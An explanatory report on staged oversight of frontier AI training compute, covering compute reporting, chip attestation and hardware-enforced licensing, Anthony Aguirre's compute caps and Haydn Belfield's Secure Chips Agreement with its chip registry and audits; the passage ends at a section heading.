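# Staged oversight of frontier AI training compute: reporting, hardware attestation and hardware enforcement

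## Training compute, AI chips and the three stages of oversight

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model. The most capable models need enormous amounts of it, and the machines that supply it are big, expensive and made by a handful of companies. Governments and researchers have therefore come to see it as a way for outsiders to monitor AI development. Several proposals would introduce this oversight in stages. Developers would first report how much compute they use. Later, their chips would produce signed evidence of that use, and eventually the chips would block computation beyond what an authority had permitted. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the researcher Haydn Belfield and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, have each published a plan of this kind, though they want different things from the final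 stage.

### Totals and speeds

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. Training means repeatedly running data through the model and adjusting the parameters to improve its output. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition, and each such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations in the training process. It distinguishes this total from the computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). In the paper's example, one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s, so it performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

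"FLOPs" and "FLOPS" usually mean operations and operations per second, respectively, but many papers use both for the number of operations, as *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) points out. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, used both quantities, with reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster at the second threshold, running at 40% of its peak, would take about a month to perform 10^26 operations.

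No cluster works at its peak for long, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission that shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper, therefore multiply four things:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time × utilisation

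Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve, typically 20% to 60%. The peak speed of Nvidia's H100 is about 10^15 FLOP/s when it stores each number in 16 bits, and analysts now use that chip as a unit: an H100-equivalent is Epoch AI's measure for any hardware with the same peak performance. Take an imaginary run on 100,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation. It comes to about 3.5×10^26 FLOP. That is in the range of real ones, since Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these figures, puts the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, at roughly 5×10^26. ("Known" matters here, because most leading developers no longer publish the details.)

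A single H100 would need more than 27,000 years for the imaginary run. Developers can use fewer chips by training for longer, but only up to a point. Runs usually last two to four months, and Epoch AI expects, for economic reasons, that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money. Growth in training compute therefore has to come largely from more and better chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, and an estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 current chips. By Epoch AI's count, the largest single data center site held about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and about 760,000 in late May 2026.

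The chips also have to work together: each handles a share of the data or a piece of the model, and they must keep combining their results throughout training. This requires very fast connections, so the chips are normally on one site. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that methods for training across distant sites are improving. If these methods become good enough, it will be much harder to tell where a cluster ends.

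### Why regulators look at compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual argument for regulating compute instead of data or algorithms: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

Training compute is detectable in that outsiders can find the large data centres that house it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site at New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the 800 or so that the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch AI finds these sites using satellite images, building permits and company announcements. It cautions that sites under 100 megawatts are harder to spot, and that a data centre may be doing many jobs at once, so an image of the building does not show whether a training run is under way.

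Compute is excludable, meaning that someone can keep others from using it. As a last resort, whoever holds a chip can unplug it. Nobody can cut off access to a published algorithm in this way. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of the RSA encryption method, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

Quantifiability is the simplest of these properties. An inspector can count 100,000 H100s, look up the chip's peak speed for dense 16-bit arithmetic on the data sheet, and know that the cluster cannot exceed 10^20 FLOP/s at that precision, whatever its owner claims. The talent of a research team cannot be measured this way.

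Compute is convenient to regulate, but Heim and Koessler consider it a crude measure of danger. They recommend thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and note that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given ability requires. A fixed threshold therefore lets through more capable models every year. By 2025, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, judged that the link between a model's main training run and its abilities had weakened further, as developers got more out of synthetic training data and extra computation when the model answers.

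### Who makes and runs the chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds a fourth property to its version of the list, the concentration of the supply chain. The chain begins with a company, most often Nvidia, that designs the chip and writes its built-in software. A manufacturer then makes the chip. For the most advanced chips, this is nearly always the Taiwanese company TSMC, which uses lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. Memory makers such as SK Hynix supply high-bandwidth memory, which goes into the same package as the processor so that data can reach it quickly. Server makers mount the chips, often eight to a machine, with power, cooling and networking. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft fill data centres with these servers and rent them to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which use them to train models.

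The two ends of the chain matter most for oversight, because the designer decides what security features a chip has and the cloud company knows who is using the chip and for how long. Some firms do several of these jobs. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models. When a firm trains models on its own cloud, its customer records are about itself.

### Signatures, roots of trust and firmware

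Attestation and hardware enforcement both depend on some ordinary computer security, starting with the digital signature. A signer uses a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a short code from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from that private key and belongs to exactly that message. If a single digit of the message changes, the check fails. A signature therefore proves where a message came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it was true when signed. O'Gara and colleagues make this point about secure key-holding modules in chips, where even perfect processing does not make the result trustworthy if the data going in is corrupt.

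A root of trust is a secret key and a checking circuit that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The chip's other security claims depend on it. In the attestation process that *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes, a key designed to be impossible to extract signs a measurement of the running software, which works like a fingerprint of the code. An outsider can then verify what is running and on which machine without trusting the software. The outsider must still trust the manufacturer to confirm which public keys belong to genuine chips. If someone opens a chip and copies its key, later signatures made with that key cannot be trusted.

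Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip, and the chip's maker can revise it without redesigning the hardware (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). A chip with signed firmware loads only code that carries the maker's signature, so the owner cannot substitute their own. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an old version with a known security flaw. Public documents suggest that the H100 has both features, according to *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024).

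### One training run under each stage

Suppose that a developer rents the 100,000 H100s for the 100-day run above, and that the law covers any training run over 10^26 FLOP.

Under reporting, the developer files a form stating the total compute used, say 3.5×10^26 operations. The authority relies on the developer for this figure but can check it against a second estimate. For each token, or fragment of text, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out the corrections to the parameters. Total compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with 1.4 trillion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens, this gives 3.4×10^26, close to the reported total. Erben and colleagues found that this formula came within about 6% of a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The authority can also ask the cloud company. Heim,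 Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the billing and technical data cloud companies already hold is probably enough to show what type of job a customer ran and how much compute it used.

A developer willing to lie can get past this check. It would have to understate the total by a factor of about three and a half to fall below the threshold, but the two estimates will still agree if it understates the number of chips and the number of tokens together. Erben and colleagues accept that such cross-checks will not catch fraudulent reports, and add that a developer could spread the run over several cloud companies or never declare it. Reporting also does not stop a training run by itself. The authority can fine the developer or have the cloud company cut it off, but only if it learns of the run in time.

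Attestation addresses false compute reports. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which shows a regulator what happened, from verification, which shows that the monitoring report is true. In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip meters its own activity, ideally inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The authority receives the chip's public key before the run starts, and the chip signs its readings with its private key. At the end of the run, the authority adds up 100,000 signed readings of about 3.5×10^21 FLOP each.

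The developer can no longer write down a smaller figure, but it can leave chips out. If it hands over readings from only 25,000 chips, every signature is genuine and the total is 0.9×10^26, which is under the threshold. So the authority also needs proof of which chips were connected to which, and O'Gara and colleagues list many open questions about how to get it. An undeclared cluster sends no readings, a gap that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies in signed certificates generally. The authority now relies on the chip designer and the strength of the chip's defences instead of on the developer. It can still halt the run only through the law or the cloud company.

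Hardware enforcement lets the chip itself halt a training run. Each chip needs an operating licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sketches a version in which the licence could contain the chip's identity and an expiry date, signed with the regulator's private key. The chip needs no internet connection, since the licence can arrive on a physical drive. A licence can also run out after a set amount of work. If the regulator licenses 10^26 FLOP for the whole run, or 10^21 per chip, chips running at 40% utilisation use this up on day 29, then slow down or stop until a new licence comes. An undeclared cluster of the same chips would also use up its licences, so hiding the cluster would no longer help the developer.

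The authority might learn less at the enforcement stage than under attestation, because a chip that applies a rule locally does not need to send out much data. But the authority has to trust that the chip will resist tampering by an owner who keeps it in a private building for years. The developer, in turn, has to trust the authority, because whoever controls the licensing key can shut down data centres. O'Gara and colleagues warn that this power would attract attackers even if the agency holding it never abused it.

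### Why the stages come in this order

The order of the stages mostly follows how much new hardware each one needs. Reporting needs none, and Ansari rates cloud companies' metadata and billing records as deployable now. Attestation needs some. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can access them through the firmware, so Ansari lists a meter fit for governance among the mechanisms that still require research and development. Full enforcement needs the most new hardware. The design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can monitor everything passing between the chip and the outside world. If anyone breaks in, the enclosure wipes the keys, and it could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Belfield, in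 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), leaves on-chip features to a third phase because developing them without making the chips too costly, slow or insecure takes time.

The stages need not arrive in this order, though. Petrie argues that existing chips could run a form of licensing within a year, through a firmware update alone, if they have the security features that the H100 appears to have, but an owner could defeat it by physically attacking the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers firmware licences very unlikely to hold against a state, and suggests adding security cameras. *Superintelligence Strategy* would accept an imperfect version first and let sturdier chips make up a growing share of the total. Weak enforcement could therefore arrive before strong attestation. It might be enough against a smuggler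 or a careless company, but new hardware is hard to avoid if a government wants to defeat the controls.

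## Anthony Aguirre's plan: from compute estimates to hardware-enforced caps

Anthony Aguirre's plan aims to stop companies from building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and accepts imperfect enforcement early on. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that nobody could control such a system and that developers should build powerful but limited tools instead. The essay proposes standard compute accounting, hard caps on compute, stricter legal liability for dangerous systems, and safety rules that tighten as models become more capable. The caps are mainly for superintelligence. Aguirre relies mostly on the liability and safety rules for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, because a cap would probably have to be very low to prevent it.

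### The thresholds and the caps

The plan in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* starts with reporting. A standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology would write a detailed method for counting compute. Developers would then report every model above 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP/s in speed. At first, they would send well-documented, good-faith estimates each quarter. The standard of proof would rise over time, until every model output, such as an answer to a user, came with a cryptographically signed statement of the total compute behind it and the speed at which the system ran.

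The caps are a hundred times higher, at 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP/s in operation. The risk tiers in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* prohibit training or deploying any model over either cap until countries agree to lift that cap.

Roughly 1,000 H100s would reach the reporting speed, and 100,000 would reach the speed cap. A system running at the speed cap would reach the total cap in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The reporting thresholds have the same ratio, so 1,000 H100s would also take about 116 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, both would take about 290 days.

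The speed cap applies only to models in use, though, so a developer could still train on as many chips as it can buy. The largest site in Epoch AI's May 2026 count, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents, would pass the training cap of 10^27 FLOP in 38 days at 40% utilisation. A developer could break that cap before its next quarterly estimate was due, which is a good reason for Aguirre's plan to go beyond reporting.

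A legal standard set in FLOP/s would also need to specify the numerical precision, or its threshold would be uncertain by a factor of more than four. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, worth some $5 million. That implies 10^16 FLOP/s per chip, which a B200 approaches only when it stores numbers in 4 bits. At 16 bits, the precision used for the H100 figure, reaching the same threshold takes about 440 B200s.

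### The compute causal graph

Published compute figures usually cover one model's own training, but Aguirre would count all the computation that led to an output. The "compute causal graph" of an output is the set of all digital computations whose results, if changed, could have changed that output. The graph includes running the model, training it and preparing its data. If some of the data came from another AI model, that model's graph counts too, and the tracing continues back until it reaches an input that a human has significantly changed. A computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect.

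The total for a fine-tuned model, which is a finished model trained a little further for a particular use, includes the original model's compute, the fine-tuning and the preparation of any data for it. Suppose a hospital uses 10^21 FLOP to adapt a model whose total is 3×10^26. The adapted model counts at just over 3×10^26, so it is above the reporting threshold even though the hospital's own compute was one ten-thousandth of that threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A register of that size is manageable, but one that also listed every adapted version would be far longer.

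The rule is most useful for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". If the teacher took 4×10^26 FLOP and the student 5×10^24, the student's own run is only half the reporting threshold, but Aguirre would count it at 4.05×10^26. Epoch AI, in an article with writers from Google DeepMind, notes that current policies typically count only the student's run, although the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's compute. Aguirre's rule would also cover reward models, which score another model's answers during training. According to Epoch AI, existing rules miss these entirely.

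Discarded trial runs do not count toward the cap if a human decided to discard them. If a developer trains ten models at 2×10^26 FLOP each and its staff keep the best, the total is 2×10^26, although the chips have performed 2×10^27. If a program picks the best model instead, all ten runs count because their results affected the output, and the developer exceeds the cap. This rule looks easy to exploit, because an employee could approve whatever the program chose.

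The compute figures can also be hard to obtain. Microsoft trained its phi-4 model partly on text generated by GPT-4o, whose training compute OpenAI has never published, so Microsoft could not calculate the total without OpenAI's help. Web pages also contain a lot of unlabelled AI-written text. A company that keeps good records could trace the causal graph within its own walls, but it would have to guess at much of the graph that involves other companies.

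Even a complete compute total counts every operation equally, however much it adds to a model's ability. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o by training it to reason at length. The extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. On a test of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high, which also had more time to think, scored 77%. The causal graph would include the extra compute but would barely reflect the improvement in ability.

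### From a pause to an international agency

In Aguirre's example of how to introduce the caps, the US executive branch first asks companies, on national security grounds, to pause any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request covers companies based in the United States, doing business there or using chips manufactured there. The government urges other countries to take similar steps and indicates that it may lift the pause if they refuse.

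In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build AI first. Aguirre's pause is narrower, since work below the cap continues and the United States can back out. Amodei also wants to slow down, and proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He and Aguirre disagree more about where to stop than about whether governments should affect the pace.

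Binding US rules would follow within about a year. Companies would have to register all training runs above 10^25 FLOP in a government database, a stricter version of the 10^26 FLOP rule in the revoked executive order. Chip makers would have to meet requirements for their hardware and its software. Any cluster with fast connections and a capacity of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission to keep computing. Aguirre notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect, and hopes to move faster by using an executive order or an existing agency.

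The United States, China and any other countries with advanced chip factories would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would hold their own chip makers to rules at least as strict as the American ones. Export controls would keep high-end chips from non-members, while members could get technical help. At first the agency would rely on figures from companies.

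Later, updated hardware would also report directly to the agency. The limits agreed between the agency and its members would become law in the members' countries. The agency could lower these limits if algorithms improved, or raise them if developers gave very strong proof of safety. Aguirre gives no dates for the international part.

### The governor

A "governor", Aguirre's term for whoever remotely controls the chips' limits, grants permission to compute. By default this is the company that sells the chips, though other arrangements are possible. The governor receives telemetry (automatic readings of how much the chips have computed) and requests to compute more. It can then license a fixed amount of work, measured in time, FLOP or possibly tokens.

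A cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 3.5×10^22 FLOP a day. A governor that licensed this much at a time could end a training run within a day by not renewing the licence. Smaller amounts would let it stop a run sooner, but a brief fault at the governor's end could then halt an honest customer's work.

The governor could also give each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to, which limits the size of a cluster, or make chips behave differently depending on their location. This would give one company a lot of power. Aguirre suggests that chips could require signatures from several governors, for example any three of five, so that none could authorise work alone. Any three could also block work by refusing to sign.

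### How close training runs have come to the cap

When Aguirre published the plan in March 2025, no one had used as much as 10^27 FLOP to train a model. xAI's Grok-3, released the month before, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has since taken the record from Grok 4. Our World in Data, which publishes Epoch AI's figures, lists Astra at about 9.4×10^26 FLOP.

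By the usual way of counting, no known run has passed the cap. But Astra's estimated compute is only 6% below it, and such estimates can be off by more than that. The database has no compute figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest leading ones.

By Aguirre's accounting, Astra has quite possibly exceeded the limit. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives the sum of pretraining and fine-tuning compute, and Epoch AI excludes compute used to generate synthetic data. For phi-4, this excluded compute equaled about a quarter of the pretraining budget. Epoch AI calls phi-4 an extreme case, but Astra would need only about 7% more compute, from synthetic data, reward models and any teacher models combined, to exceed the limit.

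Hardware capable of exceeding the cap has existed for at least a year. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do around 70 runs of GPT-4's size in 90 to 100 days. At roughly 2×10^25 FLOP each, those runs total 1.4×10^27 FLOP. 吕 (2026) reports in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* that OpenAI pretrained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that a run Anthropic has delayed to January 2027 will take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP. The proposed pause would have stopped no run under way in early 2025, but it would probably affect the next round of models now.

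### Existing chips and a handful of companies

Aguirre writes that the relevant chips "already contain the hardware capabilities needed for a first version". The appendix qualifies this, saying that software and firmware updates could meet many of the requirements but that robust, long-term solutions would need changes to later generations of chips. This fits Petrie's case for firmware licensing but is harder to reconcile with Ansari's doubts about the H100's existing counters. A first version could probably restrain companies that mostly intend to comply, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty between rivals.

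Apple can remotely lock a stolen phone, and Intel and IBM sell data centre hardware with capabilities that they unlock later for a fee. These precedents show that remote control of hardware is practical and that customers will accept it. They are not very reassuring about whether the locks would resist tampering, because a phone thief has little money and one phone, while the owner of 100,000 AI chips could afford to ruin hundreds of them looking for a way around the lock.

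The other claim is that verification needs the cooperation of only "a handful of large companies". This is close to true for chipmaking, because the supply chain is so concentrated. But Huawei has its own Ascend chips, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that runs on them. It has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. If the largest still has at least 760,000 H100-equivalents, Horinger has at least 53,000. With 53,000 at 40% utilisation, a training run there would reach 10^25 FLOP in under six days but need about 18 months to reach 10^27. American rules alone could therefore miss a lot of reportable training, although a developer could not yet use one such site to exceed the cap quickly. Covering that training requires Huawei's cooperation, and therefore an agreement with China.

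Aguirre estimates that a cluster needing the governor's permission costs about $5 million, or perhaps $22 million at 16-bit precision. Many companies, universities and government laboratories can afford that, so the controls would apply to far more organisations than the few firms that could build them.

### Faster chips, better algorithms and privacy

Aguirre concedes that a fixed speed threshold will cover smaller and smaller clusters as chips improve, and perhaps eventually single chips. The essay cites a study in which the cost of a given level of performance fell by about 30% a year. At that rate, today's $5 million cluster would cost about $140,000 in ten years. Regulators could raise the threshold, but that would exempt clusters as powerful as those they now want to monitor.

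Better algorithms are a more urgent problem. Aguirre cites a finding that image recognition needed 2.5 times less compute each year for the same performance, and accepts that a similar trend in the most capable systems would soon make a compute limit useless. After five years at that rate, a model that now takes 10^27 FLOP to train would take about 10^25. Magic, a small AI lab, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it trained a model with about 50 times less compute than DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading openly available Chinese model, and matched it at predicting text. The run cost around $0.5 million and used about 1.5×10^23 FLOP, which is about half as much as GPT-3 and far too little to require reporting under Aguirre's plan.

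Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects AI to speed up that research. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which Aguirre would start reporting. That threshold has held up better than the 10^27 cap, which no longer fits the frontier because models there can now be trained with less than a tenth of that compute.

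backslashN took the announcement as "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. By Nesov's estimate, a model at the level of Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 FLOP even with this year's more efficient methods. A cap might then still work if it were low enough. Aguirre's reply is along the same lines: the agency can lower the limit, or switch to rules based on risk or capability if compute stops mattering. But each reduction would bring in more and smaller clusters, just as faster chips were doing the same.

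AI companies have begun to discuss a limit that better algorithms would not loosen in this way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss measures the result of pretraining, so a better predictor has a lower loss however efficiently it was trained. However, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Aguirre's compute total includes that stage. A compute cap is also easier to enforce in hardware, because a chip can count its operations much more easily than it can measure how good a model is.

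Aguirre expects resistance over privacy and admits that, at the level of a country, the scheme looks a lot like nationalising computation. He argues that this would be much safer than governments and AI companies merging to control the most powerful AI. Oversight would affect only fairly large clusters and could be limited to telemetry, with no direct access to data or models. Anyone could inspect the monitoring software.

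This promise conflicts with the accounting rule. A meter records 10^25 operations the same way whether they trained one model, trained ten that the developer threw away, or answered users' questions. To work out a causal graph, the governor would have to know which runs fed into which model and where the training data came from. Aguirre says chips could eventually provide signed proof of a model's code, data and compute, which might supply some of this information without exposing the data. Until that works, regulators could either keep to telemetry and apply a cruder count or ask for records that developers guard closely.

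## Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would start by regulating who owns the chips, whereas Aguirre would regulate how much they compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a September 2024 manuscript that Belfield posted as a preprint in July 2025, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. The countries that produce the most advanced AI chips would sell them in large quantities only to countries that regulate frontier AI to a shared standard. Belfield wants frontier development to continue, but safely and securely.

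The agreement has four phases. Members would first give every state-of-the-art AI chip a unique identity and track its owners in a registry. They would then add a chain of custody and random audits. Later they would require security features on the chips, and finally they would withhold chips from countries outside the agreement. Belfield gives no dates, but thinks such institutions could take years or decades to build.

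The proposal starts from the export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022, mainly to keep advanced chips from China. Enforcing these controls already requires better tracking, so governments could begin the early phases without committing to the last one.

### The registry

Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, so the registry would track each chip from the factory to the data centre and eventually to its destruction. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough for a minimal version: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

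The paper does not explain how the six sets of reports would fit together, but the companies' places in the supply chain suggest that the reports could be checked against each other. For example, TSMC might report making 50,000 chips for Nvidia, Nvidia might report selling 30,000 to Microsoft and 20,000 to a server builder, and Microsoft might report receiving 30,000. If two reports of the same transfer disagree, someone has made a mistake or some chips are missing. Alphabet and Amazon also design chips for their own data centres, and TSMC's count would be the main outside check on those chips.

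The 20,000 chips that went to the server builder are harder to follow, because that company is not one of the six. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that chips often pass to a few large distributors, and from them to many small resellers around the world. The six companies also own only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, and Oracle is not on Belfield's list. A six-company registry would therefore record the production of nearly every advanced chip made outside China, but would have no owner's report for at least a quarter of the world's AI compute, which is where smugglers mostly work.

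Extending the registry to everyone else is partly a legal problem. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied chip registration in 2024, found that registering chips at manufacture would need the cooperation of only two or three American vendors. But requiring reports of sales between two foreign companies would need a "drastic expansion" of the rules that extend US export law to foreign products made with American technology, and allies would probably object. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, are more optimistic and think the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, could use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip.

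They may well be right about the law, since foreign resellers of these chips already have to follow American export rules. But the notices would be hard to check. When they wrote, BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a fuller registry that also records each chip's location and declared purpose, and warns that such tracking could become "symbolic rather than operational" without routine checks.

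### Chain of custody and random audits

A chain of custody records who is responsible for a chip at any time. If the chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is held responsible. Suppose a distributor in Singapore sells 1,000 chips to a reseller in Malaysia, and both report the sale to a registry. The reseller then sells the chips to a smuggler without reporting it. The registry still lists the reseller as the holder, so the reseller must produce the chips or be held responsible for their loss.

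Under current US rules, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" of the buyer's plans, though Avellar and Grunewald note that the companies cannot ignore warning signs. Investigators have to reconstruct the hardware's route afterwards. *5G CATS* (2026) describes several recent cases in which they did this from shipping and payment records months or years later. One was the arrest in October 2026 of a Californian server dealer over an alleged $300 million of diverted servers. With a custody record, investigators would at least know whom to ask first.

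This rule certainly gives each company a strong incentive to record its sales, but it may not give them the strong incentive to prevent diversion that Belfield expects. If the Malaysian reseller properly reports a sale to a shell company, the shell company becomes the last holder, and it may have no assets and disappear within a month. The rule would work better if sellers also stayed liable for careless sales, or could transfer custody only to buyers that the authority had vetted.

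Random audits would test whether the registry is accurate. Belfield argues that auditors need not check every chip, because a frontier training run needs so many chips that they would probably find evidence of diversion by checking a sample. This works for large thefts. If a data centre has lost 10,000 of its 100,000 registered chips, an auditor who looks for 50 at random has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one missing. If it has lost only 1,000, the chance falls to about 40%, and the auditor would need to look for about 300 to raise it to 95%. Smugglers could also collect 100,000 chips by buying 200 from each of 500 resellers. Auditors would quickly catch some of those resellers, but each one would lead them to only 200 chips.

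The auditor also has to check that the chips are real. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server builder Super Micro sent servers to China, then staged an inspection using dummies with copied labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest confirming serial numbers by having a powered-on chip sign a message with its built-in key.

They also propose auditing chips without site visits. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. A chip that had left the country would be unlikely to get back in time. Data centres already replace chips that fail (about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056), so removing a few more should not be much of a burden.

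### Features on the chip, and chips withheld

Belfield puts security features third because they can only be built into later generations of chips, while a registry can cover chips that already exist. Research on the features has already begun. Members could require them on every new state-of-the-art chip because, according to Belfield, members control all production of such chips.

Several of the features would make a stolen chip less useful. A limit on the speed of connections between chips would let a smuggled chip work alone but not in a large training cluster. Members could also sell these limited chips to countries they would not trust with unrestricted ones. Other chips could need regular signed approval to keep running, or permission from several parties before a large run, and members could withhold either from a missing batch. Location checks based on response times would help auditors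 keep the registry accurate, and secure enclaves (also called trusted execution environments) would make models harder to steal.

In the final phase, a country would have to track its chips and regulate its AI developers to the common standard before it could buy AI chips in large quantities. A country that did not qualify could try again once it had fixed the problem. Ordinary computing would be exempt. Belfield and co-authors had earlier estimated that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip.

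### The international AI agency

Someone has to set the standard and decide which countries meet it. Belfield gives this job to an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would also promote research and help countries share in the benefits of AI. The agency has five phases of its own, starting with work that governments had already planned:

1. National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, evaluate the leading models of 2025.
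2. The institutes share data, staff and testing methods.
3. Governments use the international AI summits to turn these methods into common safeguards, such as how well a company must protect a model from theft.
4. The agency monitors compliance. It first checks that companies have published what they promised, and later uses remote cryptographic checks of how they use their chips.
5. The agency tries out audits and inspections of the largest data centres.

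Inspectors might do no more than check randomly chosen chips and racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring features. This would protect trade secrets, but it would work only if the Secure Chips Agreement had already put those features on the chips. The agreement would also give countries a reason to accept inspectors, since they could lose their supply of chips if they refused. Inspections might still take a long time to set up. The IAEA began work in 1957, but its members didn't agree on a model for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s.

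The middle phases have not gone well. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) judges that the political economy of AI makes international coordination "close to impossible", and advises governments to prepare for what they could agree on after a crisis. Talks continue, however. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a UN session that had safe and trustworthy AI as one of its four themes, with the next session due in May 2027. At that pace, common safeguards are probably years away.

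### Why a country would comply

Belfield argues that a country opposed to the agreement could not stay at the frontier by stockpiling chips, because advanced chips go out of date within years or even months and developers have to keep buying new ones. Sales figures support this. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, by January 2026 Nvidia earned most of its AI revenue from the newer B300 and less than a tenth from the H100.

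A country that lost access to new chips could keep using the ones it had. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than that. The country would also need Anthropic's methods, which are hard to get, but no chip agreement controls them. Belfield accepts that the case for his agreement would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to train across distant sites. Algorithms have since improved significantly. Withholding chips would still hurt a country that wanted to serve millions of users or train the largest models, but it is a weaker threat than it was in 2024.

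### The comparison with nuclear weapons

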